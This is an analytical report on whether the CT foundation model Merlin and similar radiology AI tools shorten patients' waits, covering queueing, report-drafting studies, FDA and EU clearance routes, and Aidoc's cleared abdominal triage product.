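Triage software changes the order in which scans are read, but not the amount of reading. Suppose ten scans are waiting for one radiologist, each takes 20 minutes to read, and the software moves the last one to the front. That patient's wait falls by three hours, but the other nine patients each wait 20 minutes longer, so the total wait stays the same. The change is worthwhile if the patient has a perforated bowel, but a false alarm delays the other nine without helping anyone.

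How much time urgent patients save depends on how long the queue is. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied software that flags blood clots in the lungs on chest CT at one academic hospital. For patients with clots, the average time from scan to preliminary report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours, a reduction of 22 minutes (95% confidence interval 6 to 39). On nights, weekends and holidays, the average fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

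The team, from the FDA and the University of Chicago, could explain the difference with a queueing model. Studies of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, when there were fewer waiting studies to move ahead of. With three radiologists on duty, the model predicted savings of 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times. It also predicted that a fourth radiologist would reduce the working-hours saving almost to zero. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the difference. The team also discarded 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the scan times, which staff had entered by hand, were later than the report times.

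The same dependence on the queue may explain why earlier studies had different results. Thompson and colleagues cite three studies of suspected clots. One found a significant saving of 12 minutes, and the other two found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could be due to chance. For clots found on scans done for another reason, one hospital cut the median time from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. Another hospital, using scans of the chest or abdomen, found no significant change.

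*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a much larger study, followed 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots at a US health system that introduced triage software at eight sites. The average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, though it rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours for patients who did have a clot. The number of scans rose by 16%, while monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, so fewer radiologists were probably sharing the work. The software may have helped the health system handle more scans without lengthening the average wait for a diagnosis, but the study is descriptive and can't show what would have happened without it.

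The strongest test of triage is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of chest X-rays in five English hospital trusts. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues describe it in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The software moved abnormal X-rays up the queue, and the hospitals otherwise worked as usual. The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre in London, which supported the trial. But the software did not significantly shorten the time to diagnosis for the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer (a median of 44 days with it and 46 without), and their treatment did not start sooner.

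The delay came after the report, while patients waited for a CT appointment, a clinic visit and a meeting of specialists. Of more than 93,000 X-rays, only 477 led to a CT scan within the 72 hours that the health service recommends. An abdominal scan that shows a possible tumour would often lead to a similar series of appointments.

Triage has worked better where a team is ready to act. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a study of strokes caused by a blocked large artery. With software that detected the blockage, the treating team learned of it 22 minutes sooner, and patients reached the start of the procedure 23 minutes sooner. The most similar abdominal emergencies are free air and a blocked bowel, for which a surgeon may operate the same day. Both are among the findings Merlin has detected poorly.

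### Drafting the report

In the *Astra* study, four radiologists reported 40 abdominal scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Each radiologist reported half the scans with a draft and half without, then swapped the conditions after two weeks. These are the average times:

| Radiologists | Without a draft | With a draft | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two junior | 467 seconds | 392 seconds | 16% |
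| Two mid-level | 443 seconds | 415 seconds | 6% |

The savings were 76 and 28 seconds per scan, and about 30% on chest scans. Astra's developers think the abdominal savings were smaller because the drafts pointed to additional findings, such as small kidney cysts, that the radiologists then had to check. A senior radiologist who did not know which reports had used a draft rated the assisted abdominal reports about 11% more complete and 9% more accurate, so the radiologists may have spent some of the time they saved on better reports. None of the study's readers were senior radiologists, and Astra is a different system from Merlin because of its language model and further training.

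Myronenko and colleagues offer weaker evidence from NV-Reason-CT, which they report halved reading time from 26 to 13 minutes per scan. In their study, two radiologists read each of ten scans without help, then read it again with the model's report after a short distraction. A second reading of the same scan would be faster even without the report.

Evidence from everyday hospital work comes mostly from X-rays, which are much quicker to read than CT scans. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays reported with an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had drafts. The average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists rated a sample of 800 reports without knowing which had used a draft, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists who did not use the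 drafts did not get faster over the same period, which makes other explanations for the improvement less likely, but the hospital did not assign the drafts at random.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) found a far bigger effect in Singapore. Eight radiologists took a median of 2 minutes per chest X-ray without help and 32 seconds with software that sorted the queue and drafted the reports. But they did the unaided readings during live work, then read the same X-rays with the software at least four weeks later, and the two sets of times came from different computer systems. On X-rays that the software classed as normal, the median was 12 seconds, and the study did not check whether the radiologists missed more at that speed. The study also reported a 91% cut in turnaround time, but it measured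 this from the start of a reading session, so the figure does not show how long patients waited.

Some studies find little or no saving. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one of three radiologists wrote reports 27% faster with AI drafts, one was 11% faster and one was 9% slower. The overall saving of 8% could be due to chance. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of prostate MRI, cites one study in which reporting time fell from 170 to 66 seconds with AI and another in which it rose from 4.0 to 4.7 minutes. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* covers all kinds of imaging and includes 33 studies that measured time. AI saved time in 22 of them, but the saving was statistically significant in only 13.

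Much of the time saved may come from normal images. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the reading time for normal images from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds but made no difference for abnormal ones. Few abdominal CT scans are entirely normal. The chest and abdominal scans used to develop *Astra*, which include the Merlin dataset, had abnormalities in 3.9 organs on average.

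### What strong evidence looks like

The evidence is better in breast screening. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the interim results. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it.

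That saving would be hard to repeat with abdominal CT. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish screening mammogram, and the trial used AI to identify the women for whom one reading was enough. The 44% saving is therefore in the number of readings, not in minutes. A US hospital that has one radiologist read each abdominal scan has no second reading to remove. Radiologists also read screening mammograms mainly to look for breast cancer in mostly healthy women, whereas an abdominal report covers a dozen or more organs in patients who are often ill.

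### Why an accurate draft may save little

A draft can replace some of the writing, but the radiologist still has to look at the whole scan. This is especially true with Merlin, which tends to leave findings out. The time saved per scan is roughly:

net saving = writing time saved − checking time − (share of drafts that need correcting × time per correction)

Suppose a read takes 20 minutes without help. A draft saves 6 minutes of dictation but takes 2 minutes to check. If 30% of drafts need a correction that takes 5 minutes, the net saving is 6 − 2 − 1.5 = 2.5 minutes, or 12.5%. These figures are invented, though the result is within the range that Astra achieved on abdominal scans. The saving depends heavily on the corrections:

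| Drafts that need correcting | Net saving if a correction takes 5 minutes | If it takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 30% | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 50% | 1.5 minutes | 1 minute lost |
| 80% | None | 4 minutes lost |

Even for X-rays, it is realistic to expect 30% to 50% of AI results to need correction. In a large study cited by *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers accepted 70.5% of the chest X-ray reports that AI wrote without a radiologist's help, slightly less than the 73.3% they accepted from radiologists. In Singapore, Sridharan and colleagues found that radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of cases.

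False alarms also take time. With 30 findings and 95% specificity for each, as in the earlier example, a healthy patient would have 1.5 false alarms on average. If each took one minute to dismiss, they would use up more than half of the 2.5 minutes saved.

Installation also takes staff time, because staff have to connect the software to the hospital's systems, train the radiologists and fix faults. If this took 500 hours, and the software saved 2.5 minutes per scan, the hospital would need 12,000 scans to recover the time, or about four months at 100 scans a day.

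Even so, 2.5 minutes could make a large difference in a very busy department. In the simplest queueing model, with one radiologist, random arrivals and widely varying reading times, the average time from a scan's arrival to its report is:

average time = 1 ÷ (scans the radiologist can read per hour − scans that arrive per hour)

A radiologist who needs 20 minutes per scan can read 3 an hour. If 2.85 scans arrive each hour, the average time from a scan's arrival to the end of its read is 6 hours 40 minutes. Cutting the reading time to 17.5 minutes reduces that average to 1 hour 44 minutes. If only 2.1 scans arrive each hour, the same cut reduces the average from 67 minutes to 45. Patients keep this benefit only if the hospital does not use the time saved to take on more scans or employ fewer radiologists.

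### What would show that NIH's goal had been met

NIH made two claims about speed, and they need different measurements. One, made on 17 March, is that Merlin "could cut down on the time it takes to analyze and interpret CT scans". To test this, a hospital would measure how many minutes radiologists spend on each scan over several months of ordinary work, including time spent on false alarms, corrections and later amendments. The times should come from automatic records.

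NIH's headline of 4 March said that automated analysis "could fast-track clinical assessments", a claim about the patient's whole wait. The main measurement in a trial should therefore be the time from the end of the scan to a treatment decision, such as a surgeon's decision to operate on a perforated bowel. The hospital should switch Merlin on and off at random by shift or by week, with the same number of radiologists on duty. If it randomised individual patients instead, those flagged by Merlin would push the others back in the same queue, making the software look better than it was.

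The hospital should also report the waits of patients whom Merlin did not flag, and check that faster reading did not lead to more missed findings. If treatment decisions came sooner under those conditions, Merlin would have met NIH's goal for that task at that hospital. A shorter reading time alone would support only the narrower claim made on 17 March.

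## What would regulators require, and what has already been cleared?

Hospitals could run such a trial with Merlin as a research tool, but a company that wanted to sell it for patient care would normally need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No company seems to have announced FDA clearance for a product based on Merlin, or an application for one. The FDA does not normally disclose pending applications, so one could be pending. Products built on other CT foundation models already have clearance. The closest to Merlin is made by the Israeli company Aidoc and flags 11 urgent findings, mostly in the abdomen.

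### A clearance covers a use

The FDA clears a product for an intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the product does, for which patients, and who will use it. Blankemeier and colleagues tested Merlin on 752 tasks, but a company seeking clearance would have to choose a specific task rather than apply for Merlin as a whole. It might choose flagging a blocked bowel on adults' emergency scans, for example, and would then have to prove that the software does this well enough. Several products could use the same weights, but each would need its own evidence.

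The evidence behind a clearance applies to one version of the software. Aidoc's algorithm is locked, meaning that its weights stay the same in every hospital. But NIH advises users to fine-tune Merlin on their own data, which would give each of them a different version.

A maker can use a **predetermined change control plan** to describe some intended changes and how it will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, the maker might retrain its software with scans from Canon machines and release the new version only if sensitivity stayed above a stated level. But a plan covers only the changes the maker has described, so it would not let each hospital fine-tune the model as it liked. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

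It is less clear who is responsible when one organisation distributes a model and another finishes it. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of the large US practice Radiology Partners, has petitioned the FDA to settle this. It filed the petition on 12 August 2026, according to the software vendor RT Medical. Mosaic argues that a vision-language model that a developer designs, trains and markets for diagnosis is already a medical device, even if the buyer fine-tunes it before use, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, but Mosaic says this should not exempt developers who distribute such models commercially.

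Stanford gives Merlin away and does not market it for diagnosis, so the petition does not seem aimed at releases like Merlin's. But it could affect a company that sold hospitals an adapted Merlin to finish themselves. The safety argument is reasonable, since a small hospital may be unable to check a model it has bought. Mosaic also has a commercial interest, because it owns a company seeking FDA authorisation for its own models and would benefit if competitors had to do the same.

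The rules are less clear for a hospital that fine-tunes Merlin for its own patients and does not sell it. The hospital could argue that its doctors are practising medicine, but it would have no clearance to rely on if the software contributed to a missed diagnosis.

### Routes to the US market

US law puts any new type of device in class III, the highest of three risk classes, by default. The Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) sets out the alternatives to staying there:

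- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. Most radiology software takes this route.
- **De Novo classification.** If no suitable predicate exists, the maker asks the FDA to put the new type of device in class I or II. Later products can then use it as a predicate.
- **Premarket approval.** A device that stays in class III needs its own full proof of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials.

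The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide a De Novo request. Caption Health, which makes heart-imaging software, filed one on 28 September 2022 and received a decision 149 days later. The FDA did not write the new device type into its regulations until June 2026.

Class II devices must meet special controls, which are requirements specific to the device type. The type that includes Caption Health's device covers software that takes measurements from images and comes with a change control plan. Makers of this software must describe their training data and how people annotated it. They must also test the software on separate data with enough cases from important groups of patients and scanners, and tell users when it may fail.

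Most uses of Merlin would come under one of these class II types:

| Type of software | Regulation (21 CFR) | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Image processing | 892.2050 | Displays, measures or outlines |
| Measurement with a change control plan | 892.2055 | Measures, and can change as planned |
| Triage | 892.2080 | Flags scans with suspected urgent findings |
| Detection | 892.2070 | Marks places a radiologist should check |
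| Diagnosis | 892.2060 | Assesses a lesion that may be cancer, after the user has picked it out |
| Detection and diagnosis | 892.2090 | Finds an abnormality and assesses it |

Triage software is the most restricted in what it can do with its results. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that reproduces the FDA's text, it is not allowed to mark or draw attention to a specific place in the original image, or to remove a scan from the reading queue. Radiologists still read every scan as usual.

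Some software that advises doctors is exempt from FDA review, but Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from that exemption. The FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption around the turn of 2026. According to a Stat article quoted by Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), software that gives a doctor a single recommendation can now avoid review if it meets the other criteria. The article suggested this might allow generative AI to summarise a radiologist's findings without review. Merlin would not qualify because it drafts its findings from the scan itself, though a separate program that only shortened the radiologist's finished text might.

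Software that suggests diagnosis codes to the billing office after treatment might fall under the exemption for administrative software and so not count as a medical device. If a doctor saw the same codes before making a diagnosis, the FDA would probably treat the software as a diagnostic aid.

**Research use** faces fewer requirements than clinical use. A team that runs Merlin on stored scans, or on new scans without showing clinicians the results, mainly needs ethics approval and privacy safeguards. If the results can influence care, Merlin becomes an investigational device. Many diagnostic studies don't need the FDA's prior permission if the test is non-invasive and doctors confirm its results by an established method. A triage study in which radiologists still read every scan might qualify for this exemption. A study that posed a significant risk to patients would need the FDA's permission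 first.

### A failed attempt to relax the rules

In October 2025 a petition on behalf of the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let experienced makers skip the 510(k) process for many radiology products, including the triage, detection and diagnosis types in the table. Under the proposal, a company with one earlier clearance for such a product could have launched others without FDA review, although only an earlier triage clearance would have counted for triage products. It would still have needed a quality system and a plan for monitoring each product after launch.

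The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed it. The FDA replied that one clearance does not show that a company can develop the next product properly. It had looked at several years of applications under one product code for such software and had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the applicants already had clearance for a similar product.

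The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if the software went wrong. When software flags a suspicious area on a mammogram, for instance, often only a biopsy can show whether it was right. The same applies to many liver masses on CT.

The American College of Radiology surveyed its members and reported their concern, in *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), that an exemption would shift the work of checking software to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it. The public would also have lost the summaries that accompany 510(k) clearances, which the college calls the main public source on how such products perform.

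The refusal means that a company cleared to detect one condition with Merlin won't automatically be cleared to detect others. But it can include several findings in one application, as Aidoc did, or describe future additions in a change control plan.

The FDA's guidance is less settled for AI as a whole. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers a product's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring in use. The agency is still paying for basic work on how to test generative AI. In September 2026 it awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a system in which language models act as a "jury" to evaluate AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The project covers a million examinations. Cognita also hopes to sell report-writing software, so the FDA will need to make sure the method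 does not favour the company's own products.

### Aidoc's abdominal CT product

Aidoc's CARE Multi-Triage CT Body is the product most like a possible Merlin triage tool. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 7 January 2026, 112 days after Aidoc applied on 17 September 2025. Eight weeks after the clearance, NIH reported that Merlin's developers hoped to follow earlier precedents.

Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* dates Aidoc's first clearance based on the CARE foundation model to December 2024, for software that flags rib fractures. Aidoc followed it with a triage product for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and then used that product as the predicate for the new one. Both contain an algorithm that Aidoc fine-tuned from a locked foundation model.

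The new product analyses CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis in adults, with or without contrast dye. The product sends an alert if a scan appears to show one of its 11 findings. The alert includes a small, low-quality preview image labelled as unsuitable for diagnosis. The doctor who gets the alert must look at the full scan.

To test the product, Aidoc used 1,769 stored scans from six US sites. For each finding it assembled 280 scans, about half of them positive, and used some scans for more than one finding. Three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. The test scans came from different hospitals or a different period from the training scans, so some hospitals may have supplied both. Aidoc had set a minimum AUROC of 0.95, and every finding exceeded it:

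| Finding | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 0.999 | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Abscess | 0.992 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Poor blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall | 0.988 | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Kidney stone causing a blockage | 0.986 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Blocked small bowel | 0.974 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
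| Blocked large bowel | 0.996 | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Spleen injury | 1.000 | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Liver injury | 0.999 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 | 96.5% | 96.4% |

These results are much better than any other group has reported for Merlin on emergencies. In the test at Penn, Merlin's zero-shot AUROC for a blocked bowel was no higher than 0.58. Differences in patients and labels between the two tests are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Fine-tuning might close some of it, since Aidoc's figures come from a fine-tuned model.

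False alarms would still be common. If 2% of patients had appendicitis, about half of Aidoc's appendicitis alarms would be correct. About 24% of patients with none of the 11 findings would get at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent and the specificity stayed the same in ordinary use.

A hospital can choose stricter settings, because Aidoc tested four additional thresholds for each finding. At the strictest setting, about 3% of such patients would get a false alarm, but the software would miss about 12% of both blocked small bowels and kidney stones causing a blockage. At the standard setting, it would miss about 5% of the blocked bowels and 6% of the kidney stones.

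Aidoc also found that the software took an average of 45 seconds to send an alert, compared with 10.7 seconds for the aortic product. The FDA accepted these times as comparable because both allow an alert within minutes. The application includes no reader study and no evidence that patients received treatment sooner. A Merlin triage product might therefore get clearance on tests of stored scans alone, before anyone had shown that it speeds up care.

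The public summary gives the patients' ages and sexes, the makes of scanner and the thickness of the slices. It does not report accuracy for each of these groups, or the patients' race or ethnicity. Its conclusion describes both products as looking for blood clots in the lungs, which neither does. Aidoc probably copied that passage from an earlier application.

### Payment for Aidoc's product

Clearance allows a company to sell a product but does not make Medicare pay for it. In August 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services approved an add-on payment for Aidoc's product, on top of the set amount Medicare normally pays hospitals for an inpatient stay. The add-on is available for three years from 1 October 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

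The payment applies only to inpatients in traditional Medicare, so hospitals get nothing extra for patients who go home from the emergency department or for most patients under 65. The payment is also temporary, so by late 2029 Aidoc will need to persuade hospitals that the software is worth its full price.

Medicare has created a billing code for software that measures calcium in the heart's arteries and aortic valve on outpatients' chest CT scans, AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA clears Bunkerhill's AI for chest CT* reports. This could be a useful precedent for paying separately for a Merlin product that measures something on scans taken for another reason.

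Payment is harder to get without FDA clearance. The main category of US billing codes for doctors' services requires clearance for any device that needs it. A hospital that adapted Merlin on its own would probably have to pay for the software and its testing out of its ordinary budget.

### Other products on the market or under development

According to the FDA, Aidoc has since added a second device that covers four findings: a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a broken or dislocated shoulder. For the abdomen, Aidoc combines the 11 findings with three cleared earlier, so hospitals can handle all 14 in one worklist (Aidoc's *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*).

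Another company, a2z Radiology AI, has clearance for a2z-Unified-Triage. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* describes the design as a "constrained shell" around a "generalist core". The model may be able to do much more, but the product offers only narrow triage and leaves diagnosis to the doctor. Innolitics thinks this is probably the best way to get a foundation model cleared. The consultancy sells advice to companies seeking clearance, but Aidoc's experience supports its view.

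Foundation models are now cleared for more than triage. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for software that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). A similar product for abdominal CT would be harder to build because each scan has hundreds of slices and the software would have to cover many more organs.

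Companies whose software drafts whole reports are further behind. Aidoc received Breakthrough Device Designation for its chest X-ray drafting tool in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and Harrison.ai received one for its drafting software in November. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development but does not allow it to sell the product. Harrison.ai says in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that only 16% of products with the designation have received marketing authorisation.

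Harrison.ai also says in a press release that draft reports cut reading time by 49% in a pilot study. The software is still investigational.

### Which uses of Merlin would be easiest?

No use of Merlin has a guaranteed route, but the existing products suggest how hard each would be:

| Use | Likely route | Difficulty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining and measuring organs | 510(k), image processing or measurement | Lower | Many similar products, and radiologists can see most errors |
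| Triage of urgent findings | 510(k), triage | Moderate | Clear precedent, but Merlin is weak on emergencies |
| Marking findings for the radiologist | 510(k), detection | High | Merlin gives no location, and the maker may need a reader study |
| Naming the type of tumour | 510(k), diagnosis, or De Novo | High | Mistakes can delay cancer treatment |
| Drafting reports | Probably De Novo | Very high | Errors can occur anywhere, and test methods are unsettled |
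| Predicting disease within five years | Probably De Novo | Very high | The benefit depends on what doctors and patients do next |

Organ measurement may be the easiest use of Merlin to get cleared, but it would be a poor business. Companies already sell measurement software, and in a test by Merlin's developers with full training data, Merlin was no better than the free program nnU-Net. To compete, a company would need to offer a measurement that hospitals want and other products lack.

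**Triage** is more promising. The rules suit Merlin's design because a product that flags a whole scan does not need to show where the problem is. A maker could use Aidoc's or a2z's product as its predicate, and would then need to fine-tune Merlin for a few emergencies and test it on scans from several hospitals. Matching Aidoc's test would take about 140 positive scans per finding, labelled by several radiologists. Merlin's test set contains too few cases of most emergencies, and a company would need a commercial licence to use it.

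The maker could also choose findings that Merlin detects well, but few of these are well suited to triage software. Ascites and an enlarged spleen, for example, are not usually urgent enough to justify moving a scan up the queue.

Software that marks findings needs stronger evidence because it may change what radiologists report. Under FDA rules for some detection and diagnosis products, makers must show that radiologists perform better with the software. The American College of Radiology suggested replacing these comparisons with tests of the software alone for products that only qualified readers may use. The suggestion applied to products that the Harrison.ai petition would have exempted, but the FDA refused the petition, so the existing rules still apply.

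Report drafting has most of these problems. A draft can contain hundreds of statements, any of which might be wrong, and Merlin's drafts also omit findings. The maker would have to show that reports written with the drafts are at least as accurate as those written without them, across all the conditions the product covers.

Disease prediction has one precedent, Clairity Breast, which received De Novo authorisation from the FDA in 2025. It estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram, and doctors already have ways to act on that estimate, such as extra screening. A company that wanted to predict osteoporosis from CT might make a similar case, since a bone density test could confirm the result. A product that covered all six diseases in Merlin's test would be harder to justify, because each disease would need its own evidence and advice to doctors.

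### What Europe requires

FDA clearance does not apply in the European Union, where a maker needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation to sell its software. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, or class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For all these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body has to check the maker's quality system and evidence. Software that flags a perforated bowel could easily fall into one of the higher classes.

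The EU's AI Act adds requirements, including ones on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, for medical AI that a notified body must assess. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying and simplifying these requirements, partly because they overlap with the rules for medical devices.

European hospitals can make devices for their own patients without a CE mark if they have a suitable quality system and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. This exemption might suit an openly released model like Merlin. A hospital could fine-tune the model but could not supply the result to another legal entity. The justification will become harder to make as more companies sell abdominal CT software.

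### Who could apply

A company or institution must take legal responsibility for any product submitted to the FDA. Stanford could do this itself, but universities more often leave it to a company. The maker must register with the FDA, report serious incidents and keep the software secure. It also needs a quality system, and the FDA adopted the international standard ISO 13485 for these systems on 2 February 2026.

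A graduate research project is unlikely to have followed such a system, so a maker would have to document and test Merlin's software as if it had come from an outside supplier. The public release would help, because the maker could describe the training data in much more detail than it could for a closed model. The maker would also need suitable rights to the data.

One of Merlin's two first authors already runs a company with the means to do all this. Blankemeier is co-founder and chief executive of Cognita (Business Wire), which Radiology Partners' Mosaic bought in November 2025. Cognita's models can draw on Radiology Partners' practice, which reports having more than 4,000 radiologists and handling over 55 million imaging studies a year (Radiology Partners, 2025). At the time of the sale, Cognita was running large trials to support future FDA authorisation, according to *Radiology Partners'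 Mosaic acquires Cognita Imaging to scale AI in radiology* (Iversen, 2025).

Cognita also has Breakthrough Device Designation, but for a model that reads chest X-rays. In November 2026 Mosaic reported that its vision-language models increased detection by about 40% on average across more than 237,000 examinations, with error rates similar to or lower than those in radiologists' original reports (Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* (2026)). These are a company's claims about its own models, and there is no public sign that any of these models uses Merlin.

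NIH's March announcement did not mention Cognita, which Mosaic had bought almost four months earlier. It described Blankemeier only as having done the work while a graduate student at Stanford. Knowing that Blankemeier was developing commercial products in the same field would have helped readers judge the announcement's quotes about Merlin's potential. Cognita's work also makes it less certain that Merlin itself will reach the FDA, because the company has its own models and far more data than Stanford released.
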